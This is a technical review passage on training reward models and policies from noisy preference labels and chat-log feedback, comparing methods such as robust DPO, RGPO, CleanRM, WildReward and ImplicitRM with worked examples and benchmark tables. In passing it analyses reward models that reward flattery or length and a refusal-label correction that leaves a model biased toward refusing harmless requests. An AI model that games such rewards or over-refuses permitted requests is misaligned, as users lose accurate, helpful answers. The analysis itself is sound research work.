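Suppose a rater is right 90% of the time. If the policy gives the label a 50% probability (p = 0.5), the label has a 90% chance of being correct. That chance falls to 50% if the policy gives the label a 10% probability, and to 8% if it gives the label a 1% probability.

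In the second step, the method trains the policy with weight w on the recorded label and 1 − w on the opposite one. It then sets each rater's reliability to the average w of that rater's labels and repeats the cycle.

When a rater's reliability is above one half, w is always higher than p, so even a distrusted label still moves the model slightly towards the preference it records. This differs from the account by Cao and colleagues, who write that a label with a very low w reverses the direction of training. As with Hölder-DPO, a label's effect shrinks as the label becomes less plausible, and other labels have to outweigh it.

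The researchers trained two models on preference pairs and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, where an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a reference model. The figures are win rates adjusted for answer length.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with label smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| Robust DPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Hölder-DPO | 30.1% | 39.3% |
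| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

Cao and colleagues did not flip any labels in this experiment, and the two methods designed for flipped labels gave little benefit. With Llama, both did worse than ordinary DPO. The preferences in these datasets came from reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how the methods handle human mistakes. It also had no separate raters, and RE-PO treated all the labels as coming from one person.

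The 7-point gain for Mistral depended on starting with a reliability of 0.9. With starting values of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, the win rate was between 30.9% and 31.4%, which is 2 or 3 points above DPO.

A better test used MultiPref, a dataset that records which of 227 people made each comparison between answers. RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. The gains also held with a different LLM judge.

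*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability from the raters' labels alone, before training the policy. Its method, RGPO, builds a three-by-three table for each rater, showing how likely the rater is to choose A, B or a tie when each of those is the true answer. The table can capture habits such as calling too many pairs a tie, which a single reliability score would miss.

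Suppose raters can choose A, B or a tie, and three choose A while two choose B. Each of the three picks the correct option 40% of the time and each wrong option 30% of the time. Each of the other two picks the correct option 80% of the time and each wrong option 10% of the time. If A, B and a tie are equally likely beforehand, the probability that B is better is about 95%, even though most raters chose A.

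RGPO then gives modestly more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters agree. With the default formula, if five equally reliable raters split 3–2 on a pair, it gets a weight of 0.51. If they all agree, it gets 0.88.

The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B trained with DPO.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3% | 36.9% |
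| MultiPref, majority label | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| MultiPref, RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| HelpSteer2, majority label | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| HelpSteer2, RGPO | 31.8% | 36.7% |

RGPO helped on both datasets, but on HelpSteer2 it did little more than undo the harm from ordinary training. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated each label's position in the record as if it identified a rater. MultiPref's results are more informative, although many of its lowest reliability scores belong to raters who gave very few labels.

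RGPO also discards more pairs, because it counts more of them as ties, which DPO can't use. In MultiPref, 29% of pairs count as ties under RGPO, compared with 12% under a simple combination of the labels. Huang and colleagues see this as removing noise. But Zhang and colleagues, who studied the same dataset, attributed most of its disagreement to taste, so RGPO may be removing many pairs on which people sincerely disagree.

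### Comparing labels on similar answers

Another way to spot a wrong label is to check whether other evidence contradicts it. Co-teaching, a method from 2018, trains two models together. Each model selects the examples whose labels it fits most easily, and the other trains on them. The two models start from different random values and so make different mistakes, which gives each some protection from the other's errors.

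Pan and colleagues instead compare each label with the labels of similar answers. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of items so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. One set contains the answers with their recorded labels, and the other contains the same answers with the reward model's predictions. The difference is large if the matched answers differ in meaning or if the label differs from the prediction. The method matches only part of the data, for example 80% if the expected noise is 20%, and leaves the remainder, where the differences are largest, out of training.

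A later paper by an overlapping team, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, adds a small set of labels that are known to be correct. It uses ratings of single answers as good or bad, and it allows the error rate to vary from answer to answer. For each answer, a small network estimates μ, the chance that a good answer would get the label "bad", and ν, the chance that a bad one would get the label "good". The method then proceeds in three steps:

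1. It converts each recorded label r (1 for good, 0 for bad) into an estimate of the true one, (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).
2. It matches these estimates to the clean labels of similar answers and adjusts the network until the matching is as cheap as possible.
3. It trains the reward model with a corrected loss, which is the robust DPO formula with separate error rates for each answer and each direction.

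If μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3, a "good" label becomes 1.17 and a "bad" one becomes −0.5. These values average 1 for truly good answers and 0 for truly bad ones, though they make no sense as individual ratings.

The researchers kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest. They used another reward model's scores to make some answers more likely to be mislabelled than others. The table shows R², the share of the variation in clean test ratings that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model's predictions were worse than predicting the average rating every time.

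| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Co-teaching | 0.006 | 0.407 | 0.685 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM did best on all three datasets. Using one error rate for every answer, as robust DPO does, removed most of the benefit. That may help explain why robust DPO has done poorly outside the simple case Chowdhury and colleagues designed it for.

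### Correcting the reward during reinforcement learning

Developers can also apply the correction later, to the rewards that train the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, and a reward model or a program scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers that scored above average more likely and those that scored below average less likely.

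Suppose each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0 and 20% of the rewards are flipped in each direction. The formula from CleanRM's first step turns a reward of 1 into 1.33 and a reward of 0 into −0.33, which are also the weights in robust DPO. This correction does not change the updates in standard GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the formula's shift and scaling. If developers leave out the division, the correction makes each update 1.67 times as large, which restores the strength lost to the flips.

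Noise-corrected GRPO is more useful when the error rate differs between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model passes 40% of bad answers if they are long, but only 10% if they are short. Without a correction, long bad answers get an average reward of 0.4 and short ones get 0.1, so the policy learns to write longer bad answers. Correcting with the right error rate for each length would bring both averages to 0. The developer first has to discover that length affects the errors, and can't do so from the noisy rewards alone.

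Pan and colleagues used GRPO in a simpler way, correcting the reward model and leaving the algorithm unchanged. Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 for safety on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, when trained against their corrected reward model, CleanRM, up from 0.665 when trained against an uncorrected one.

### Artificial and real errors

Most of these results come from labels that the researchers corrupted themselves.

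| Work | Labels with artificial errors | Unaltered labels |
|---|---|---|
| Afsharrad and colleagues | Random labels in HelpSteer2 | Used as the clean baseline |
| Im and Li | Random flips and uncertain labels | Used as the clean baseline |
| Hölder-DPO | Random flips, up to 40% | HH-RLHF |
| RE-PO | Only to check reliability estimates | Reward-model labels and MultiPref |
| RGPO | None | MultiPref and HelpSteer2 |
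| SelectiveRM and CleanRM | Flips that depend on the answer | Used for testing |

When researchers add errors to the labels themselves, they know the correct label and can check whether a method finds it. But this setup also guarantees that the original labels are right and that most labels on any kind of answer are still correct, so a method that follows the majority label among similar answers will do well.

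Using unaltered labels avoids this problem, but nobody knows which of those labels are wrong. The experiments with RE-PO and RGPO measure success by whether an LLM judge prefers the trained policy. If the judge and the raters share a bias, such as one toward compliments, a method could score well while strengthening that bias.

### When the majority is wrong

Return to the case in which all 100 people would prefer B on reflection, but a compliment in A sways 60 of them. A developer who assumes a 20% error rate would use robust DPO with e at 0.2. The correction changes the share for A from 60% to

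(0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.67

The correction changes the 60:40 split in favour of A, the worse answer, to 67:33. If the policy was equally likely to write either answer before training and β is 0.1, the best policy is about 58 times as likely to write A as B without the correction and about 1,000 times as likely with it.

The other losses can be worked out in the same way, for labels that the model can't tell apart by any other feature.

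| Method | Predicted share who prefer A |
|---|---|
| Label smoothing (e = 0.2) | 56% |
| DPO | 60% |
| Robust DPO (e = 0.2) | 67% |
| R3M (λ = 0.5) | 67% |
| RE-PO (reliability 0.8) | 67% |
| Hölder-DPO (γ = 2) | 100% |

Hölder-DPO pushes the model furthest toward the majority choice because of the shape of its loss. With h = 3s² − 2s³, where s is the predicted share for A, the loss is −h for a label favoring A and h − 1 for a label favoring B. When 60 labels favor A and 40 favor B, the average loss is −0.4 − 0.2h, which is lowest when the model is certain of A. Generative reward models have the same problem when their reward depends only on matching the label.

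These results would be good if the 40 labels for B were slips, since everyone would then want A. With the true slip rate of 40%, robust DPO would also reach 100%. The calculation is the same for flattery, so a method that uses only these labels can't be right in both cases. RE-PO estimates the reliability, but that doesn't solve the problem, because on these labels alone its final estimate equals its starting value, whether that is 0.8 or 0.9.

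SelectiveRM would probably fail too. If people reward compliments in many similar answers, the correct labels will differ from most labels on those answers, and the method would discard them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may work poorly when noise resembles a systematic pattern. Co-teaching has the same weakness, because both models would easily learn to favour compliments. Cao and colleagues warn that RE-PO could treat wrong labels as correct if the starting model is badly misaligned.

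Estimating rater reliability can work if the people who resist flattery are also more accurate on other comparisons. Suppose three raters fall for the compliment and two don't. If the three are right on 70% of other pairs and the two on 90%, weighting their votes by accuracy gives a probability of about 86% that B is better. But if flattering answers are common throughout the dataset, the three swayed raters will agree with the majority more often, and the method may rate them as more reliable.

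CleanRM has the best chance of correcting a directional bias, because its clean labels provide outside information. Suppose 60% of people call a bad but flattering answer good, and 10% call a good answer bad. The formula then gives bad answers an average of (0.6 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.6), which is 0, and good answers an average of 1. This works only if the clean labels cover flattering answers and come from people who noticed the flattery. Pan and colleagues suggest getting clean labels from expert audits or repeated annotation. An expert might notice the flattery, but asking more people the same question would reproduce the bias in the clean labels.

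None of these methods handles sincere disagreement well. If 60 people firmly want A and 40 firmly want B, no label is wrong, and ordinary DPO already estimates the split correctly. Robust DPO and Hölder-DPO exaggerate the majority, and RGPO may drop the pair. Clean labels don't help, because somebody has to decide which preference counts as clean. For example, Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two reasonable replies, one offering practical help and the other empathy. They assume the true preference is for practical help, so they count a rater's choice of empathy as a wrong label.

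## Reward models built from chat logs and clicks

The methods in the previous section start with recorded labels. An ordinary chat log has none, because the user sees a single answer and then writes another message, copies some text, clicks a button or leaves. Peng and colleagues built reward models from what users wrote next. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used copies and likes, and studied how to interpret the many answers that get neither.

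### From follow-up messages to labels

Peng and colleagues built their reward model, WildReward, from WildChat conversations in English and Chinese. They first removed requests that depended on images, web searches or outside documents, and conversations with more than 20 turns of history. They then used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model with published weights, to sort each follow-up message into one of five levels of satisfaction, based on the message and the request and answer before it.

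| Level | Example from the instructions | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "You forgot to mention the limitations." | 2 |
| Neutral | "Okay, next question." | Discarded |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

The researchers defaulted to neutral when there was no strong evidence of an attitude, because users often ask follow-up questions even when they are dissatisfied. The reply about the status email would probably count as an error correction here too.

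Most follow-ups were neutral and very few were positive, so Peng and colleagues looked for praise that the first pass had missed. They relabelled a neutral message as positive if it came within two turns of a positive one and was similar in meaning. They assumed that someone who praised one answer was probably content with nearby answers on the same topic. This added about 12,310 positive examples, a 29% increase. The assumption held for 18 of the 20 examples they checked, but that sample is too small to give a reliable error rate. The assumption would fail for a user who reworded a question until the model got it right, because the final thanks could also count in favour of an earlier failed answer.

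The last step corrected the labels on complaints about justified refusals. The same language model checked whether the answer was a refusal and, if so, whether the request was harmful. This changed only about 572 labels. The researchers then discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left 186,000 examples.

### Ordinal regression

Each of these examples has one answer and one level instead of a preference pair, so Peng and colleagues used ordinal regression, a method for labels that have an order but no fixed distance between them. Let x be the conversation with its answer and y the label from 1 to 4. The reward model estimates three probabilities: that y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss for one example is

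−Σₖ [ 1(y > k) · log P(y > k | x) + (1 − 1(y > k)) · log(1 − P(y > k | x)) ], for k = 1, 2, 3

where 1(y > k) equals 1 if the label is above k and 0 otherwise. Each label thus settles three yes-or-no questions, and the loss adds up −log of the probability that the model gave to each correct answer. The reward is the expected label:

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x)

Suppose the three probabilities for the long status email are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The reward is 2.6. The loss is 0.72 for a label of 3, 1.13 for a label of 2, 2.92 for a label of 4 and 3.32 for a label of 1. Training on a label of 2, which marks error correction, would raise the first probability and lower the other two.

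Unlike a reward for matching verdicts, this loss preserves divided reactions. If 60% of users are clearly satisfied with an answer and 40% reject it, the loss is lowest when all three probabilities are 0.6, which gives a reward of 2.8. But an answer that 80% of users engage with positively and 20% correct also gets 2.8, from probabilities of 1, 0.8 and 0. The policy receives only the total, so a divisive answer can earn the same reward as a fairly good one. The total also treats the four levels as evenly spaced, which the training loss does not assume.

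### Benchmark results

Peng and colleagues trained WildReward on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and compared it with eight conventional reward models. The table shows accuracy in percent. The middle column gives the best conventional model of the same size on each test.

| Test | WildReward, 8B | Best conventional, 8B | Best conventional, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
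| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 89.8 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 56.9 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.1 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.1 | 70.2 |

WildReward came first on two of the seven tests. Its clearest lead was on the hard version of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore length and style. Peng and colleagues suggest that users complain about long, wrong answers, so a model trained on their reactions learns not to reward length. Another possible reason is WildReward's base model, Qwen3, since most rivals use older Llama and Gemma models. The researchers didn't train Qwen3 on ordinary preference pairs for comparison.

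WildReward trailed seven of the eight conventional models on RewardBench. It was also 2.1 points behind the best model at predicting human preferences, a task where real users' reactions might have helped most.

Peng and colleagues built pairs of training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many distinct users as the other, and the set with more users consistently produced the better reward model. More users bring a wider range of opinions, topics and writing styles, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

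WildReward was more likely to rank two responses correctly when the gap between their scores was larger. On the normal version of RM-Bench, it ranked 87% of pairs correctly when the gap was at least 0.2, which was the case for about half of the comparisons. After the researchers fitted a simple correction on half of the questions, its confidence on the rest differed from its accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model.

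Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts. During training, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair for DPO. The model's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM chose the pairs. With answers sampled before training, the average reached only 58.6.

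### What 572 labels changed

To see what each cleaning step contributed, Peng and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter version without that step. The effect was largest on the safety questions in RM-Bench, where the better answer is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful reply if it is harmless.

| Training data | Accuracy where refusing is better | Accuracy where helping is better |
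|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the recovered praise | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without the corrected refusal labels | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Correcting 0.3% of the training examples raised accuracy on harmful requests by 62 points but lowered it on harmless requests by 25 points. The average of the two accuracies rose from 63% to 81%, so the trade-off looks worthwhile, but the corrected model seems biased toward refusals.

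A few hundred labels could matter this much because refusals are rare in chat logs and users seldom thank a model for one. Without the corrections, nearly every refusal in the data was probably labeled as bad, which left the reward model with little evidence that refusing is ever right. The boundary between good and bad refusals therefore depends heavily on one language model's few hundred decisions about which requests are harmful.

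### One language model's reading of the user

The same language model also interpreted every other user's messages. If a message was unclear, the model's instructions allowed it to assess the answer itself and record positive engagement for a good answer or rejection for a poor one. This weakens the neutral default, because such a label reflects only the model's assessment and nothing from the user.

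Peng and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but the share of positive labels gives a hint. In their first count, which used stricter instructions, about one in 18 messages with a clear attitude was positive. In the final dataset, it was about three in ten. Praise recovered from nearby turns explains only a small part of the increase. The rest must come from the broader definition of positive engagement, the model's own assessments, or both.

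Language models are poor at guessing how satisfied a user is from an answer alone. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges' guesses with 90 users' own ratings of 6,474 answers. Ordinary judges' guesses had a correlation of 0.13 to 0.21 with the users' ratings. A judge that also had a summary of the user's past ratings reached 0.36, but simply reusing one of the same user's earlier ratings reached 0.33. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports that four LLM judges predicted researchers' satisfaction with personalised reports no better than a rule that always gives the most common answer.

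Labels are more trustworthy when the model relies on the user's words, but praise seems harder to recognise than complaints. When Nam and colleagues checked the sentiment labels manually, 69% of the positive ones were right, compared with 85% of the negative ones.

The problem also affects one of WildReward's tests. Peng and colleagues took 948 new examples from WildChat and checked whether the reward model scored answers that pleased users above answers that didn't, even when the prompts differed. WildReward did much better than conventional reward models. But the test labels came from the same pipeline as the training labels, so part of its advantage may be that it had learned how gpt-oss-120b labels messages. Two of the researchers checked roughly 1,000 examples and dropped about 50, but they were mainly looking for complaints that reflected personal taste. WildReward's training data had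 no filter for such complaints, unlike the data that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used.

The circularity is only partial, because a user who writes "I asked for Python, not C++" gives the labelling model specific information, and RM-Bench has its own answer key. To measure how much the users contributed, researchers could have gpt-oss-120b label the same answers without the follow-up messages and train a second reward model on those labels. If that model performed as well as WildReward, the users' reactions would have added little.

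### When silence hides approval

WildReward learns nothing from people who leave without writing, and those who do react aren't typical. Whether the bias is positive or negative also depends on how they react. Written complaints far outnumber praise in WildChat, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 76% of the thumbs ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude in October 2024 were positive. The paper warns that users who give ratings are a self-selected group.

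Wang, Yang and colleagues describe this selective feedback with two hidden quantities. Y* is 1 if the user approves of the answer and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on approval, for example by copying or liking the answer, and 0 otherwise. The log contains only their product:

Y = Y* × T

A copy or like appears only if the user approves of the response and also acts on that approval. When neither appears, the user may have been satisfied but not clicked, or may have been dissatisfied. The heart reactions used to train Meta's reward model were ambiguous in the same way.

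Suppose a chatbot writes 200 farewells and 500 factual answers. People like to respond to a warm goodbye with a click, but someone who has just found a fact usually returns to work without clicking.

| | Farewells | Factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shown | 200 | 500 |
| Answers liked | 100 (50%) | 400 (80%) |
| Chance that a user who likes one clicks | 20% | 1% |
| Clicks | 20 | 4 |
| Clicks per answer shown | 10% | 0.8% |
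| Clicks ÷ chance of a click | 100 | 400 |

A reward model that counts a missing click as dislike would estimate approval at 10% for farewells and 0.8% for factual answers, so the policy would learn to favor farewells. The last row corrects this with propensity weighting, which counts each click on a farewell as 1/0.2, or 5, and each click on a factual answer as 1/0.01, or 100. The weighted totals match the 100 farewells and 400 factual answers that users liked.

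Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, built this weighting into a training loss for recommender systems, where a missing click may mean that the user never saw the item. If θ is the chance that someone who likes an item clicks on it, the loss is

(Y/θ) × loss for "liked" + (1 − Y/θ) × loss for "disliked"

A clicked farewell gets a weight of 5 on "liked" and −4 on "disliked", while one without a click gets a weight of 1 on "disliked". Over all 200 farewells, 180 without a click and 20 with one, the weights on "disliked" add up to 180 − 80 = 100, the true number of disliked farewells. This formula is a special case of the one in CleanRM, where the only possible error is that a liked answer looks disliked.

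The correction is right on average but can be far off in a single dataset. With 400 liked factual answers and a 1% chance of a click on each, the number of clicks typically varies by about 2 in either direction, so the estimate varies by about 200. There is a 2% chance of no clicks, which would give an estimate of zero. The estimate for farewells varies by only about 20.

A common compromise, called clipping, sets a minimum for θ. With a minimum of 5%, each click on a factual answer counts as 20, and the typical variation falls from 200 to 40. But the four clicks then stand for only 80 liked answers, an approval rate of 16%, so farewells again score higher than factual answers.

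### Estimating approval and clicking together

Propensity weighting requires the chance of a click, which a chat log doesn't contain. Wang, Yang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, tries to estimate it from the same data as the reward. Two small networks read a language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. One estimates p, the probability that the user approves, and the other estimates t, the probability that the user acts. An answer with a click was certainly liked, on the method's assumptions. For an answer without one, the probability that the user liked it anyway is

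p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

ImplicitRM uses these probabilities as labels for the approval network, trains the click network in a similar way, and repeats the two steps. In the example, with p at 0.8 and t at 0.01, a factual answer without a click has a 79.8% chance of having been liked. The 496 factual answers without a click therefore count as 396 liked answers, and the four clicked answers bring the total to 400.

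The method relies on three assumptions:

- A click always means approval. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that accidental clicks break this assumption, and so would a user who copies a paragraph of the status email in order to rewrite it.
- For a given prompt and answer, the chance of acting doesn't depend on whether the user approves.
- The estimated probabilities are correct. The researchers prove that the loss is unbiased, meaning right on average, but only under this condition.

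The third assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose the networks start with p at 0.1 and t at 0.08 for factual answers. The product is still 0.008, so these values predict the clicks equally well. An answer without a click then has a 9.3% chance of having been liked, and the estimated number of liked answers comes to 50 out of 500. The approval network's target is therefore 0.1 again, and training doesn't correct the wrong estimate. The formulas also treat the two networks identically, so the clicks can't be used to tell which network represents approval.

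Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, worked out when clicks on search results can separate these two factors. The same kind of result has to appear under different conditions, for example in first and fifth place. Its relevance stays the same, so any change in clicks must come from its position, and enough such overlaps link all the positions together. ImplicitRM has no such overlap, because both of its networks depend on the same prompt and answer. If it does separate approval from clicking, something else must explain it, such as the starting values or the limits on what small networks can represent.

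### Tests with simulated clicks

For their experiments, Wang, Yang and colleagues took three datasets with ratings, divided the answers into liked and disliked ones, and simulated all the clicks. The table shows each reward model's R² on the true labels.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Basic propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
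| NNPU, which assumes one click rate | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| SelectMix, a method for noisy labels | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM did best on all three. In the main experiment, the language model beneath the two networks was a conventional reward model, so its representations already contained information about human preferences. But the gains were similar with ordinary language models. With Qwen3-8B, for example, ImplicitRM raised R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.479 to 0.755.

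However, the simulation leaves out the problem that the farewells illustrate. According to the paper's appendix, the chance of a click depended only on whether the answer was liked. The researchers then hid or added clicks at random among the liked answers, so every liked answer in a dataset had the same chance of a click. The experiments show that ImplicitRM can find liked answers among those without clicks, but they do not test whether it can cope with click rates that differ between kinds of answer.

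When Wang, Yang and colleagues froze the click network, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF fell to 0.646. They take this as evidence that click rates vary, but in this simulation the drop more likely came from using a wrong rate for every answer.

The simulated clicks were also plentiful. As the researchers lowered the share of liked answers that received a click from 90% to 10%, ImplicitRM's lead over the method that counts a missing click as dislike grew from about 0.10 to 0.65 on UltraFeedback. Real rates can be much lower, as Nam and colleagues found for thumbs ratings.

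The reward models also worked for safety training. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.926 on HarmBench after training with ImplicitRM, compared with 0.838 when silence counted as dislike and 0.903 with SelectMix. The evaluation counted every refusal as safe and didn't measure helpfulness. WildReward's results suggest that helpfulness is worth checking, because better judgement of harmful requests came with worse judgement of harmless ones.

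### When the click probability is wrong

An error in the assumed click probability passes straight into the estimate. The table shows what happens to the four clicks on factual answers.

| Assumed chance of a click | Estimated number liked | Estimated approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 800 of 500 | 160% |
| 1% (correct) | 400 of 500 | 80% |
| 2% | 200 of 500 | 40% |
| 20% | 20 of 500 | 4% |

At 2%, the estimate for factual answers is 40%, already below the farewells' 50%. That is still closer to the truth than the 0.8% estimated without any correction. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) found the same asymmetry in simulated search clicks. Overestimating small click probabilities still gave better rankings than using no correction, while underestimating them could make rankings worse by giving a few clicks very large weights.

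Search engines can measure these probabilities by swapping results. In that paper's experiment, a live search engine for scientific articles swapped its top result with a randomly chosen lower one for a week, and the researchers compared how often people clicked the same result in each position. Chatbots have no obvious equivalent, because a conversation would stop making sense if a farewell were swapped with a factual answer.

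The same gap in knowledge affects developers who only want to know how satisfied their users are. Suppose 1,000 answers get 8 thumbs up and 12 thumbs down. Those counts would result if 80% of users were satisfied, and 1% of satisfied and 6% of dissatisfied users clicked. The same counts would result if 40% were satisfied and 2% of each group clicked.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, measured the effect of selection bias by simulating thumbs ratings on UltraFeedback. The plain average of the ratings differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models that grouped conversations by topic but assumed little about click rates were off by 22 to 33 points. Adding rough prior estimates of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click reduced the error to 4 to 13 points. Morandi and Viswanathan say that developers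 can get these estimates from any feedback channel, but the counts in such a channel already reflect both satisfaction and willingness to click.

Developers could get the missing rates by asking a random sample of users, including silent ones, whether they liked an answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, did something similar for the AI summaries that appear above search results. They collected 6,589 satisfaction ratings through a pop-up questionnaire and compared them with what the same users had done on the page. Some selection bias remains, because people choose whether to answer a pop-up. Developers can also use such ratings to check whether an action means approval. A user who spends more than 30 seconds on a web page after reading the summary may be looking for something the summary left out, or may have found the summary interesting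 enough to read on.

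## Learning directly from the user's reply

The user who wrote "ugh, way too long, but thanks I guess" said what was wrong with the email, but a reward model built from chat logs would give the policy only a number. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model that can read the comment often corrects its answer. The improvement disappears when the conversation ends, so several recent methods try to make it permanent by training on the content of the comment.

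### Rescoring each token in hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses the model as its own teacher, in a method called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). Distillation trains one model to match another's output probabilities. In SDPO, both are the same model given different prompts.

The method starts with the conversation so far (x), the model's answer (y) and the user's next message (o). It adds o to the prompt as a message from the future that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. It recomputes the probability of each token in the old one, and the change becomes that token's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

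A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here y_i is the token at position i, and y_<i are the tokens before it. The table applies the formula to a few tokens from the long status email, using invented probabilities.

| Token | Probability before the reply | Probability given the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi" | 0.60 | 0.63 | +0.05 |
| "hope", in "I hope you are well" | 0.40 | 0.04 | −2.30 |
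| "late", in the news about the project | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| "Friday", the new deadline | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| "Additionally", which opens the third paragraph | 0.20 | 0.01 | −3.00 |

Training would discourage the pleasantry and the third paragraph but not the deadline. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a low score would discourage the deadline as much as the padding. "Ugh" and "thanks I guess" contain no instruction, so they would probably have little effect on these numbers.

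The method can also be described as moving the model's next-token distribution at each position towards the one it produces with the user's message in the prompt, by reducing the KL divergence between them. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the two descriptions give the same update on average.

### Results from real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations containing about 50,000 follow-up messages. An earlier team had selected these conversations, roughly 3% of WildChat, for signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for revision. For the last row of the table, Kleine Buening's team used 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead. The hard prompts are mostly mathematics and coding tasks.

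| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval (instructions) | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
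| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Most of the gains are small. Qwen3-4B had the largest, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, but also the one notable loss, from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at interpreting what a follow-up implies about the earlier answer.

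When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so copying those answers doesn't explain the gains. But they didn't train a model on follow-ups from unrelated conversations, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on the users' comments. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) includes such a control for mathematical reasoning, using critiques of a different problem.

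### Why unrelated messages barely count

Many follow-ups have nothing to do with the previous answer. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a short project-status email and then writes "What is 27*4?" The question has no bearing on how the email should be written, so each token in the email has about the same probability with or without the follow-up. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore about 1, and its logarithm is about 0.

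This is useful because developers don't need a separate classifier to discard new requests. The evidence comes from illustrative exchanges, in which unrelated messages occasionally produced slightly positive advantages. The run on random conversations also suggests that irrelevant messages do little harm, though the gains were smaller and the score on hard prompts fell.

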